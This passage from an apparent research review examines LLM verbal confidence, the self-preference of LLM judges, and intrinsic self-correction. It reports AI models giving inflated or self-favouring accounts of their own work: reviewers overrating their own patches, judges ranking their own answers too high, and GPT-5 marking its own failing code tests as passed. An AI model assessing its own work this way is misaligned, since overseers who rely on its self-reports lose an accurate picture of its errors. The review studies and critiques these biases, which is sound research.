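Gemini's reviewers predicted 77% success for patches that worked 22% of the time, but most of this severe overconfidence was there before any patch existed. Seeing the patch raised GPT's average estimate by 3 points and lowered the other two models' averages. The reviewers also had no sign that the work was theirs, since each saw the patch in a new session. Kaddour and colleagues' forecasting and reviewing agents had not committed to anything, so commitment can't explain these results. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) nevertheless cites them as a match for its suggestion that agents are overconfident because an agent that has committed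 to an action will justify it.

The forecasts also separated successes from failures slightly better than the ordinary reviews did. AUROC was 0.62 for forecasts and 0.58 for reviews with GPT, 0.64 and 0.55 with Claude, and 0.53 and 0.51 with Gemini. None of these differences is statistically significant. For GPT, the 95% interval runs from 0.50 to 0.75 for forecasts and from 0.46 to 0.70 for reviews. Kaddour and colleagues call it suggestive that forecasts did better with all three models, but if there were no real difference, all three results would still point in the same direction about a quarter of the time by chance.

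They suspect that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from how hard the task is. In one task involving a browser's dark mode, the forecaster gave a 45% chance of success because it doubted that the agent would know an exact setting name. The reviewer saw code that looked sound and gave 82%, but the patch failed.

Bug-hunting gave the lowest calibration error for all three models, for example 0.24 for Claude against 0.37 with the ordinary review. But when most patches fail, any prompt that lowers every estimate will improve calibration, so Kaddour and colleagues checked whether estimates fell further for failing patches than for working ones. GPT's estimates fell by 0.12 for failing patches and 0.11 for working ones (p = 0.70), Claude's by 0.16 and 0.08 (p = 0.09), and Gemini's by 0.18 and 0.05 (p = 0.18). The prompt may have helped Claude and Gemini find real faults, but with so few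 working patches the evidence is weak. For GPT, statistically rescaling the estimates from the ordinary review reduced the calibration error to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for bug-hunting. But with an AUROC of 0.58, the rescaled estimates would mostly be close to the 35% average and so do little to separate working patches from failing ones.

The researchers also asked for estimates partway through each attempt. Claude's average fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters, yet its reviewers gave the finished patches 61%. Falling confidence did not help predict failure, because the drop was about as large in successful attempts as in failed ones, and Claude's was slightly larger in the successful ones (p = 0.04).

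In a smaller test with 25 tasks, GPT rated its own patches 23 points higher than Gemini's (p = 0.001), and Gemini also rated GPT's patches higher than its own, by 19 points. GPT's patches succeeded more often in the main experiment, so both models' ratings may reflect the quality of the patches rather than self-preference by GPT.

### Why the two studies differ

Both studies asked for a percentage in words, so the type of confidence measure can't account for the difference. The information each model had probably matters more. Kale's forecasters had only the question and an instruction not to solve it, while Kaddour and colleagues' forecasters could search the whole code repository. A better-informed forecast leaves less room for improvement. After the attempt, Kale's models saw a written answer that they could check by reading, whereas a reviewer of a patch has to work out how changes in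 several files will behave without running them.

Chance may account for the rest. The intervals in the coding study are about 0.24 wide, and the typical gain in Kale's open models was 0.04. A gain that small in coding agents could easily go undetected in 100 tasks.

A longer task does not by itself make later estimates worse. *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on 100 household tasks in a simulator. Before starting, each model listed the requirements it expected to meet and gave its confidence that the list was exactly right. After finishing, it listed the requirements it had met. The second list was more accurate for all eight models, while AUROC rose for five and fell for three.

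Confidence rose too, and the calibration error afterwards was still between 0.09 and 0.35. Some of the rise was justified, because the confidence concerned the list rather than success, and a model that correctly reports a failure should be confident. But confidence also rose when the models were wrong. The simulator sometimes made an action fail without an error message, and models often reported progress when nothing had changed. When they kept the same forecast after such a false report, their confidence in it still rose, though by less than after real progress. At each step, the models received a history that included their own earlier reports. Yang and colleagues did not test the models without those reports, so the increase could come from misreading the scene, rereading the mistaken report, or both.

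### Where a stated confidence comes from

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer updates a list of numbers for every token, called its activation, using information from earlier tokens. Researchers can fit a simple formula, called a probe, to predict something from these numbers, such as whether an answer is right. If the probe works, the information is present, but the model may not be using it. To test whether it is, researchers change the numbers and see how the output changes.

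Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, used both methods, mainly on Gemma 3 27B. The model answered trivia questions, and the researchers then put each question and answer into a new prompt, followed by a request for the model's confidence in the answer. They wanted to know whether the model computes its confidence when it reaches the request or has already done so by the end of the answer.

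The evidence suggests that the network computes its confidence at the line break right after the answer. Adding a pattern typical of high confidence to the activation there raised the confidence the model later stated, and adding a low-confidence pattern lowered it. The same change one token later had no effect. When the researchers scrambled the answer, confidence fell to its lowest level, and restoring only the line break's original activation brought part of it back. They also took this activation from a question the model was unsure about and inserted it into one the model had been sure about. The model then stated lower confidence on the second question, although its text had not changed.

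Experiments that blocked the flow of information between tokens supported the same account. When the researchers stopped the last token of the prompt from drawing directly on the question and answer, the stated confidence changed no more often than in a control test. With a short prompt, cutting that token off from the line break changed the rating in about 21% of trials, roughly twice the control rate. So the model seems to assess the answer as soon as it has read it, before being asked for its confidence, and retrieve that assessment later.

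The confidence signal is much weaker just before the answer. A probe at the line break accounted for about 75% of the variation in stated confidence (an R² of 0.75), while one at the token before the answer accounted for about 20%. Interventions at the earlier token had no effect on confidence. The difference in R² is not very surprising, since confidence in a particular answer must depend partly on words that the model has not yet written. The lack of effect from the interventions is stronger evidence that stated confidence isn't just a readout of the signals that produced the answer. The probabilities of the answer's tokens also explained only 10% of the variation in stated confidence. The researchers connect this to Fleming and Daw's second-order model, in which confidence comes from a separate evaluation of the choice.

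Kale found that, in the open models, probes predicted correctness better after the answer than before it. But a predictor trained to imitate the later probe, using only activations from before the answer, closed more than half of the average gap in AUROC in each subject. This suggests that much of the information the answer seems to add can be predicted from the question.

### Confidence as readiness to commit

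A model can evaluate its answer without estimating the chance that the answer is right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had eight models answer questions and state their confidence. In a later request, each model saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". Nothing in the first stage mentioned this choice.

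Verbal confidence predicted the choice better than it predicted correctness, by an average of 0.16 AUROC over 46 combinations of model, test and prompt. For token probabilities, the difference was close to zero. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), four models' verbal confidence was worse than token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones, but it improved predictions of when the models would decline to answer.

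A gap like this can arise from an ordinary estimate of correctness. If a model withholds every answer with confidence below 0.50, its confidence will perfectly predict whether it withholds an answer, but will predict correctness only as well as the model can estimate it. Kumaran therefore removed the part of verbal confidence that token probabilities could explain. In the four models that answered without reasoning first, the remainder still predicted the choice to withhold (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49).

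The activations showed the same separation. In Gemma 4 31B, a probe just after the answer predicted the later choice with an AUROC of 0.94 and correctness with an AUROC of 0.66. A probe at the end of the question, before the model answered, scored 0.68 and 0.53. Pushing activations in a direction specific to low verbal confidence made the model withhold more answers, so the signal affects behaviour as well as predicting it.

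Kumaran interprets verbal confidence as a measure of how ready the model is to stand by its answer. But verbal confidence and the decision to commit both involve judging a finished answer, whereas token probabilities come from the moment of choosing. Seeing the answer could therefore account for part of what verbal confidence and the decision share, for instance by inflating confidence. The second stage always showed the model its answer, so the experiment can't separate a general readiness to commit from an effect of seeing the answer again.

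### Components that raise confidence in wrong answers

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, that produce high confidence in wrong answers. After a model answered incorrectly, they replaced its answer with the right one in the assistant turn and measured how much the model's preference for high confidence numbers over low ones changed. They traced much of this change to about ten components, mostly in the middle and later layers. Largely the same components mattered across different sets of questions.

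Suppressing these components reduced Llama's calibration error on one set from 0.57 to 0.02. A standard rescaling of the model's stated confidence reduced it to 0.01. The researchers report no AUROC, so it is unclear whether suppression also made the model better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. The intervention is more useful as evidence that these components raise confidence.

One control test by Zhao and colleagues comes close to comparing a model's own answer with someone else's. When asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, Qwen wrongly answered "architect". The researchers replaced this with the correct "politician", with "political leader", with the plausible but wrong "priest" and with "board game". Across many such questions, all four kinds of replacement lowered the preference for high confidence by similar amounts, between 7.7 and 8.7 points of raw score. They conclude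 that the components respond to the answer the model gave and are largely insensitive to whether that answer is correct.

The way cases were selected makes this result look stronger than it is. The researchers searched for components using only cases in which replacing a wrong answer with the correct one sharply lowered confidence. In other cases the correct answer raised confidence, and a different set of components was responsible. Choosing cases that start with unusually high confidence also makes a drop likely whatever the replacement. And a model that assigns the highest probability to "architect" should be less confident in the alternatives, whoever wrote them. Every answer appeared in the assistant turn, so the test changed the answer's content but not its apparent author.

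### What this means for an answer the model sees again

None of these studies compares the same answer with and without a sign that the model wrote it. Any such sign would have to be in the text, because a model's activations depend only on the text it has received. An answer that the model wrote and an identical one that a researcher pasted into the same place therefore produce the same activations, and the network keeps no separate record of having written the first. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues relied on this when they put answers back into the prompt.

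Those cues could change the assessment at the end of the answer, or only the number that the model later states. Recording the activation after the same answer in an assistant turn and in a user turn would help to tell these apart. If the confidence signal were already higher at that point in the assistant turn, authorship would be affecting the assessment itself.

The before-and-after studies also show that a rise in confidence is hard to interpret when the measure changes along with the timing. A token probability taken before the answer and a percentage stated afterwards come from largely different computations, so the gap between them doesn't show that seeing the answer inflated the model's confidence. Using the same measure with the answer shown and with it hidden avoids this problem.

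If verbal confidence partly reflects readiness to commit, it may also react more strongly than other measures to signs that the answer is the model's own. Consistent with this, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that, on average, moving an answer into the assistant turn raised verbal confidence more than it raised P(True). Llama 3.1 70B was an exception, since the confidence it expressed in phrases rose less than its P(True).

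## Tests of models as judges of their own work

Most of the experiments on stated confidence used short answers. Developers also ask models to judge longer work, such as essays, programs and medical advice, because human reviewers are slow and expensive. The judge is often the model that produced the work. *The Quiet Bundling* found that coding agents overwhelmingly choose themselves as judge when they write programs that call AI models.

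In a typical test of self-preference, the judge sees the answers in a new conversation, where neither an assistant turn nor a label shows which answer is its own. Any favouritism must therefore be a response to the text. Favouritism is hard to establish, since a good model may prefer its own answers simply because they are better.

### Why a win rate is not enough

The simplest measure is how often a judge prefers its own answer to a competitor's. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models each answer 620 questions from practising doctors and then rank all eight answers to every question. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of the competing answers, but most of the other judges' rankings favoured Opus too. Qwen3.8 27B preferred its own answer in only 18.8% of comparisons, so a test based on wins would find no bias. But its answers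 were the weakest of the eight, and it ranked them a little higher than the other judges did.

Scores can also mislead, because some judges are strict with everyone. On a scale from 0 to 5, GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, but it ranked them above 93.7% of competing answers.

If there is an independent verdict on which answer is better, researchers can separate deserved votes from undeserved ones. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, write the net bias as

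bias = (share of comparisons lost × rate of voting for its own answer when it lost) − (share won × rate of voting for the competitor when it won)

Suppose a judge's answer is better than a competitor's in 70 comparisons out of 100. The judge votes for its own answer in 63 of those 70, and in 12 of the 30 where the competitor's answer is better. It votes for its own answer 75 times instead of 70, a net bias of 5 points. The net bias is small because the 12 votes the judge wrongly gave itself are partly offset by the 7 it wrongly gave the competitor. Recent studies therefore concentrate on the comparisons where the competitor's answer is better. In this example, the judge votes for its own answer in 40% of them.

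### Recognition and familiarity

Two studies from 2024 proposed the explanations that researchers still test. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng had models judge news summaries, and found that self-preference was correlated with a model's ability to recognise its own summaries. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri instead emphasised familiarity, which they measured by perplexity. Perplexity is low when a model finds a text predictable:

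perplexity = exp(−average log probability of each token)

Wataoka and colleagues found that model judges rated answers with low perplexity more highly than human evaluators did. The lower a text's perplexity, the more predictable it is to the model. A model's own writing is usually predictable to it, so a general preference for predictable text would look like self-preference. A judge with that general preference should favour another model's answer just as much when it is equally predictable, whereas a judge that favours answers it recognises as its own should do so only if it mistakes the other model's answer for its own.

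Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, re-tested 50 widely cited findings, including judges' self-preference, on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They fitted trends to see how much of each effect remained, and classed 22 findings as expired and 17 as weakened. Self-preference was one of only three that had strengthened. However, they kept each study's original set-up. If that set-up did not fully control for answer quality, better answers from newer models could also make the measured self-preference larger.

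The finding that models abandon correct answers when challenged is out of date, so current models may change their answers much less often when given opposing advice than the models Kumaran and colleagues tested.

### Votes for a wrong answer

Even when a model votes for its own inferior answer, it may not be favouring itself. If it got a question wrong, it may also be unable to tell a right answer from a wrong one. A model that guesses between the two will vote for its own wrong answer half the time, so a test that counts every such vote as self-preference will show a rate of 50%.

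Roytburg and colleagues designed a control for this. They first select the questions on which the judge's answer was wrong, or worse than a reference answer from another model, and record the probability that the judge votes for its own answer over the reference. They then look for other models whose answers to the same question also lost to that reference. Each of these takes the place of the judge's answer, and the judge votes again. The self-preference that remains is the average of

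P(vote for its own inferior answer) − P(vote for another model's inferior answer)

over all the selected questions. The question is equally hard for the judge both times, so its difficulty should largely cancel out. The researchers applied the control to reproductions of four earlier studies, with 16 models and nine datasets. The table gives some of the results.

| Judge | Task | Rate before control | Excess after control | Inferior answers |
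|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Maths problems | 30.6% | −5.1 points | 144 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Maths problems | 54.1% | 20.0 points | 20 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | MMLU | 65.4% | 23.3 points | 58 |
| GPT-4 | News summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 points | 59 |

A negative number means the judge was less likely to vote for its own inferior answer than for another model's. GPT-4's result is striking because Panickssery and colleagues had found self-preference when models judged news summaries.

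On average, the control removed 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the experiments no longer showed a significant effect. This average is a poor guide to how harmful self-preference is, because much of what the control removed was guessing rather than preference, and because it combines judges that favour their own answers with judges that disfavour them. Some large models keep a substantial bias. On MMLU, seven of the eleven judges still showed a significant excess, and in the Qwen2.5 family it rose with size, from 2.8 points in the 3B model to 19.3 in the 72B model.

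Some of this remaining bias could come from repeated mistakes. A judge that misreads a problem may misread it the same way while judging, and so vote for its own earlier answer because it matches the new result. Another model's wrong answer will often be different and would not get that vote. Roytburg and colleagues checked this by using only replacement answers that made the same error as the judge's own. The results were consistent with the main analysis, though less precise, so repeated mistakes probably don't explain all of the remaining bias. The control is weaker for open-ended tasks, because other AI models decide which answer is inferior, and two answers that both lose to the same reference can still differ a good deal in quality.

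The researchers also compared the uncertainty of the votes using entropy, which is highest when the two options are equally likely. Entropy was similar for votes on a judge's own answers and votes on the replacements, which the researchers take as further evidence that uncertainty, not narcissism, drives the votes. But entropy doesn't depend on which option is favored. If a judge gives its own answer a 65% chance of being better and, in a separate comparison, gives the replacement a 35% chance, the entropy is the same in both cases despite the 30-point preference for its own answer.

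A related difficulty is that strong models' mistakes can be harder for any judge to find. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had twelve models check work against a rubric, a list of yes-or-no criteria. For programs, each criterion was a test of the code. When GPT-5's own programs failed a test, GPT-5 wrongly marked it as passed 38.0% of the time. It made the same error an average of 1.9% of the time for programs by models from other families.

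But GPT-5's programs failed few tests, and those failures tended to be subtle. When Pombal and colleagues compared GPT-5 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone, using only the 209 tests that both models' programs failed, the ratio dropped to 5.5, with a 95% interval from 3.1 to 12.8. That is still a large bias, although part of it may come from GPT-5 repeating the misunderstanding that caused the bug. With simpler criteria, such as whether a text avoids commas, most ratios were only slightly above 1, and the researchers report a significant bias for just two of the twelve judges.

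### Comparing answers of equal quality

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) paired answers that were about equally good. Twenty models answered 100 questions, and two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer out of ten. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points. In a sample chosen to include many close calls, human experts agreed with this classification for 79.8% of pairs.

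Each of the twenty models then chose twice between its own answer and an equally good one, with the order reversed the second time. Yang and colleagues counted a choice only if the model picked its own answer both times. As a baseline, they used pairs of equally good answers by two other models, designated one as the target, and counted how often the judge picked the target both times. Self-preference is the rate at which a model picked its own answer both times minus this baseline rate.

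Yang and colleagues found that eight models favoured their own answers, nine disfavoured them and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, picked its own answer in 74.1% of pairs against a baseline of 43.4%, a self-preference of 0.31. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own in 19.3% against a baseline of 42.2%, a self-preference of −0.23. More capable models were not generally less biased.

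Subtracting the baseline doesn't appear to remove a judge's general preferences for length or style, contrary to the paper's claim. Suppose a judge always prefers the answer with more bullet points. When both answers come from other models, the target will have more bullet points about half the time, so the judge will pick it in about 50% of pairs. If the judge's own answers are full of bullet points, it will pick those far more often, and the difference will look like self-preference. A negative score could likewise mean that a model's writing lacks some feature that the model rewards as a judge. The baseline does correct for judges whose choice depends on the order of the answers.

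The correction for order also shows how unreliable some of the judges are. Either answer in a baseline pair could have been the target, so a judge that always chose the same answer in both orders would score about 50%. Four of the nine models that disfavoured their own answers had baselines of 11% or less, which means they chose the same answer in both orders in at most about a fifth of pairs, so their negative scores are poor evidence of a real bias against their own answers.

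### Comparing judges of the same answer

Ansari and colleagues avoided the need to match answers by holding the answer fixed and changing the judge. For each answer they calculated

rank bias = average place given by the other seven judges − place given by its own model

On average, judges placed their own answers 1.22 places higher than the others did, with a 95% interval from 1.18 to 1.26. All eight had a positive bias. A judge that beats a given share of its seven competitors must have a corresponding average place, so the published win rates also show roughly where each judge put its own answers:

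| Judge | Win rate of own answer | Place given by own model | Average place given by others | Rank bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.7% | 1.4 | 3.7 | 2.22 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 18.8% | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.32 |

GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own answers near the top, while the other judges ranked them near the middle. Opus appears to have a much smaller bias, but the other judges already ranked its answers second on average, so Opus could not have ranked them much more than one place higher. A very good model's rank bias is therefore weak evidence of how far it would raise a mediocre answer of its own.

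The physicians' blinded review of the answers is not complete, so a single judge could be right about its own answer while the other seven are wrong. But the judges can't all be right, because the average win rate in any one ranking of eight answers is 50%, and they gave their own answers an average of 65%. If there is a correct order, the judges therefore placed their own answers about 1.07 places too high on average. The other 0.15 of the measured 1.22 places arises because each judge that moves its own answer up also pushes the others' answers down.

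The bias barely changed (1.26 places) when the researchers removed the scoring criteria and asked only for a ranking on 100 of the questions. It was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62 places, when the same models judged simulated patient consultations, and it did not clearly grow as the consultations got longer.

These results seem to contradict Yang and colleagues, who found that nearly half of their models disfavoured their own answers. But the two studies tested different models and used different baselines. Yang and colleagues measured whether a judge picks its own answer more often than a typical answer of the same quality, while the medical study measured whether the judge favours that answer more than other judges do. If all judges, including the model itself, disfavoured a model's style, the first method would give a negative score and the second a score near zero.

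The direction of the bias also seems to vary between model families. Llama 3.3 70B disfavoured its own answers in Yang and colleagues' test. When Pombal and colleagues had models grade medical conversations, two Llama 4 models were stricter with their own work than with other families', while GPT-5 gave its own conversations a relative bonus of about 4.6 points out of 100.

### Why judges favour their own text

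Pombal and colleagues tested both of the 2024 explanations on nine open-weight models. To test familiarity, they sorted all the outputs by how predictable they were to each judge. Within the most predictable quarter, they took the ratio of the judge's leniency toward its own work to its leniency toward other families' work. If familiarity explained the whole bias, this ratio should be 1. It was 1.48 for programs, 1.03 for medical conversations and 0.94 for instruction-following. The first two are significantly above 1, so familiarity doesn't seem to explain the whole bias, but the medical effect is tiny. A quarter of the outputs is also a broad range, and a judge's own outputs may well be the most predictable ones within it, so familiarity could still explain some of the difference. The other three quarters contain too few of the judges' own outputs to be informative.

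To test recognition, the researchers asked each judge whether it had written each output. The ratio was 1.88 for programs the judge correctly said it had written and 0.72 for programs it had written but did not claim, so the judge was stricter with those unclaimed programs than with other families' programs. The corresponding ratios were 1.01 and 0.78 for medical conversations and 1.16 and 1.09 for instruction-following.

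This fits the recognition account, at least for code, but a judge may also be more likely to claim a program as its own because it looks correct. It would help to check how judges rated the programs they wrongly claimed. If they were equally lenient with those, believing they wrote a program would matter more than having written it. That would agree with Chae and colleagues' label experiment, in which false labels raised ratings as much as true ones.

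For 200 of the questions, Ansari and colleagues showed the judges which model had written each answer, and the average rank bias fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15. So either the judges could already identify their own answers, or the bias did not depend on their doing so.

A comparison between model families suggests that they did not need to. The eight judges included two models from each of four companies. Judges placed their family's two answers 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. Ansari and colleagues point out that this average includes each judge's rating of its own answer, so it does not isolate the effect of family. But combining it with the rank bias of 1.22 does allow a rough separation. Let a be how much higher a judge places its own answer than other families' judges place it, and s the same for the answer of the other model in its family. Then

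(a + s) / 2 = 1.27

a − s / 7 = 1.22

The second equation contains s / 7 because one of the seven outside judges belongs to the same family. The solution is a ≈ 1.39 and s ≈ 1.16, so on average a judge promoted the other family member's answer more than four-fifths as far as its own.

Self-recognition can't easily explain this, unless judges regularly confuse the two models. Shared training is a more natural explanation. Two models from one company probably acquired similar standards for what a good answer contains, and each applies them both when it writes and when it judges. For medical advice, these may include how many caveats to give or how much detail to add. Length shows how much such preferences can matter, since doubling an answer's length was associated with a gain of 1.31 places.

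If self-preference comes from standards that a model applies consistently, telling it to think harder may not help. Roytburg and colleagues found that reasoning before the verdict reduced the bias in some cases and increased it in others. In Pombal and colleagues' instruction-following test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged 84% of criteria correctly at its default setting and 92% at each of the three reasoning levels tested. However, a larger share of its remaining errors were in its own favour. The ratio of its errors on its own work to those on other model families' work rose from 0.98 to about 1.6.

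Other methods did better. Yang and colleagues had judges choose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority choice, which reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. When Pombal and colleagues replaced GPT-5 as the judge with a majority vote of five models from different families, the ratio for GPT-5's programs fell from 20 to 4.2.

### Preference without commitment

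In the medical study, the other model in the family favoured the answer nearly as much as the model that gave it, even though it had no earlier turn to be consistent with. Most of the bias therefore doesn't depend on having produced the answer. It is better described as a preference for a certain kind of text, which includes the model's own answers.

A model's preference for its own work is also present from the first reading, so it need not involve any confidence inflation. A judge in a new conversation may overrate its own essay on first reading and overrate it by the same amount on every later reading. Preference and inflation can also occur together. In Khullar and colleagues' experiment, the neutral rating already included any preference the model had for its own code, and presenting the code in an assistant turn raised ratings further.

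A judge's preference for an answer doesn't show that it is confident the answer is right, because it can rank its own answer first among eight and still consider it poor. To link preference to confidence, researchers would have to ask the judges for the probability that each answer is correct. They would then have to compare a model's estimate for its own answer with the estimate from another model in its family, both in a new conversation and in the one that produced the answer.

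## Tests of whether models correct their own mistakes

A model that ranks its own answer first may still change it when asked to check its work. If seeing its earlier answer inflates a model's confidence in it, the model should tend to leave its mistakes uncorrected. Researchers test this through intrinsic self-correction, in which a model revises its answer without outside feedback such as a failed test or a user's objection. The first careful tests found that models instead gave up too many right answers.

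### Asking older models to look again

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models answer a question, review the answer for problems, and answer again using the review. On grade-school maths problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and 89.0% after two. Llama 2's fell from 62.0% to 43.5% and then 36.5%. GPT-3.5 lost about one percentage point on the maths problems, but its accuracy on a multiple-choice test of common sense fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round.

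Inflated confidence can't explain these results, because it would have made the models keep their right answers as well as their wrong ones. The request for a review seems to have worked like the opposing advice in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, as a hint that something was wrong. Its wording also mattered. Llama 2 scored 43.5% on the maths questions when asked to report any serious problems, but 58.0% when asked to verify the answer and explain.

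Earlier studies had reported large gains from self-correction, and Huang and colleagues traced them to flaws in the experiments. Some studies had asked the model to revise only the answers that the answer key showed were wrong, so no right answer could become wrong. Under this procedure, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on the common-sense test. Other studies had not accounted for the extra model calls. One round of self-correction takes three calls, and a majority vote among three separate answers, which takes the same number, raised GPT-3.5 from 76.7% to 82.5% on the maths problems. In a third group, the review prompt included instructions missing from the first prompt. When Huang and colleagues put the full instructions for one writing task into the first prompt, the model scored 81.8, and self-correction lowered that to 75.1.

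### Counting fixes and breaks

Overall accuracy hides much of what a second look does. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 open-weight models and sorted the questions by whether the answer was right before and after revision. Four of the results show how much the pattern varies:

| Model and test | Stayed right | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Stayed wrong | Change in accuracy |
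|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B, reading | 2,767 | 40 | 96 | 367 | +1.7 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B, reading | 2,762 | 159 | 122 | 227 | −1.1 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, maths | 186 | 44 | 381 | 708 | +25.5 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, maths | 1,005 | 44 | 130 | 140 | +6.5 points |

On the reading test, Llama 3.1 70B fixed 35% of its errors and OLMo only 21%. Llama still ended up worse off, because it also broke 5.4% of its right answers, against 1.4% for OLMo. The general relation is

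change in accuracy = (share wrong at first × share of those fixed) − (share right at first × share of those broken)

Suppose a model corrects 30% of its wrong answers and changes 2% of its right ones to wrong ones. If it starts at 60% accuracy, it gains 10.8 points. If it starts at 95%, it loses 0.4 points, because it has so few errors to correct that it introduces more than it removes.

A model can correct some wrong answers by chance, without being able to find its mistakes. If its second answer is drawn independently from the same distribution as the first, a question it gets right with probability p goes from wrong to right with probability p(1 − p), and from right to wrong with the same probability. Corrections and new errors would then balance on average, so only a surplus of corrections suggests that the review helped.

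Llama 3.1 8B's gain of 25.5 points may overstate how often it corrected itself, because its starting score of 17.4% is suspiciously low for problems of a kind it can often solve. Zhang counts an answer as wrong if the scoring program can't read it, so some of the 381 fixes may be second replies that were just easier for the program to read. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) attributes most apparent self-correction in small and mid-sized models to artefacts of this kind, which can produce false losses as well as false gains.

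On 1,319 maths problems, OLMo 3 7B corrected no wrong answers and changed no right answers to wrong ones, so its score stayed the same. But in 432 of those cases, the model never said whether to keep its answer, and the program kept it by default. Those unchanged answers are not evidence that the model chose to keep them.

Zhang also gave 11 models five different instructions for revising the same first answers on the reading test. All five lowered average accuracy, and a neutral instruction lowered it least. More forceful instructions to switch added more changes from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

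### The same error in two places

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tests whether a model that leaves an error alone could have fixed it, which the evidence above does not show. It places the same wrong answer either in the assistant turn, where the model continues writing from it (the internal condition), or in the user's message, where the model replies to it (the external condition).

The test has 286 trivial errors, such as 1 + 1 = 3, and 1,313 solutions to grade-school maths problems in which GPT-4.1 had planted a mistake. Another 448 are flawed solutions that language models had produced on harder problems. Tsui defines the self-correction blind spot as

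blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an internal error / accuracy after an external error)

Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 65.2% of the grade-school problems after an external error and 1.9% after an internal one. This relative drop, called the blind spot, was 97%. The average blind spot over 14 models, all tested without a reasoning mode, was 64.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%.

Adding the word "Wait" after the internal error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. On the grade-school problems, the models' average accuracy after an internal error rose from 18.3% to 79.6%, close to the 88.1% they reached when the error was external. The models therefore had the knowledge to fix most of these planted errors and used it when given a one-word prompt.

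The blind spot may have nothing to do with confidence. When a user sends a wrong answer, the model has to write a reply, and a correction is an obvious thing to include. When the model has just written "The answer is 3" itself, it has finished its task and will most likely end its turn. Adding "Wait" keeps it writing but also suggests a mistake, as do "But" and "However", which helped somewhat less. Testing a neutral word that only kept the model writing would help separate the two effects. Tsui accepts that the design can't vary role and position in the conversation independently, and so draws conclusions about conversational role, not authorship.

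Every item in the test also contains an error, so the 89.3% doesn't account for any right answers that "Wait" would lead a model to abandon. Zhang's results with forceful instructions suggest there could be many.

The blind spot is much smaller for errors that models make naturally. Tsui showed three open-weight models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, their own errors in a user message. The models reached the right answer only 4.3% to 10.8% of the time, depending on the model and the source of the errors. In the other cases, moving the error to a user message didn't help. The simplest explanation is that the model couldn't solve the problem, though some of these failures may have other causes.

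Tsui also examined how an error's position affects activations in two small models. Tsui calculated the average difference between a model's activations at the end of an internal error and at the end of the same error in a user message, then subtracted that difference while the model processed an internal error. On the grade-school problems, this raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a random change of the same size had no effect. The role markers therefore alter a computation that affects correction. Tsui did not measure whether the subtraction also lowers the model's confidence in the error. "Wait" hardly changes the activations along this direction, so it must work mostly through a different mechanism.

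### A proposed mathematical explanation

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, claim to prove when the blind spot occurs. They treat an error in the model's output as a small disturbance to its activations, which each later generation step multiplies by a matrix. A disturbance that shrinks by 10% per step falls to 12% of its original size after 20 steps, while one that grows by 5% per step more than doubles. The theory combines the matrices from all the steps into one and uses its spectral radius ρ, the size of its largest eigenvalue. According to the main theorem, a model has a blind spot exactly when ρ is at least 1, which means the disturbance doesn't fade.

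This argument depends on treating an internal error as a disturbance to the activations and an external error as text, but in Tsui's experiment both are text. It also assumes that a model will correct an error whose effect fades, but the model might just as well continue as if there had been no error and leave the wrong statement uncorrected.

The second theorem has more serious problems. It states that a word like "Wait" triggers correction if its strength is above (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ), but in the proof the strength must be below that value. If ρ is greater than 1, the threshold is negative, so by the stated condition any word should work. Petrova and Vejsiu explain the success of "Wait" by setting ρ to 0.95, but at that value their main theorem predicts no blind spot to remove.

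Their data don't support the theory either. They report an average blind spot of 64.5% across four language models before any remedy, but the figures they give for the individual models, 64.2%, 61.5%, 9.8% and 7.4%, average 35.7%. The paper is not a sound basis for choosing between explanations of Tsui's results.

### Reflection in reasoning models

Reasoning models had small blind spots in Tsui's test, and some were slightly more accurate after internal errors than after external ones. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3 14B reached the right answer after 11.7% of internal errors. The rate was 84.3% with reasoning on, and 86.8% with reasoning off and "Wait" added.

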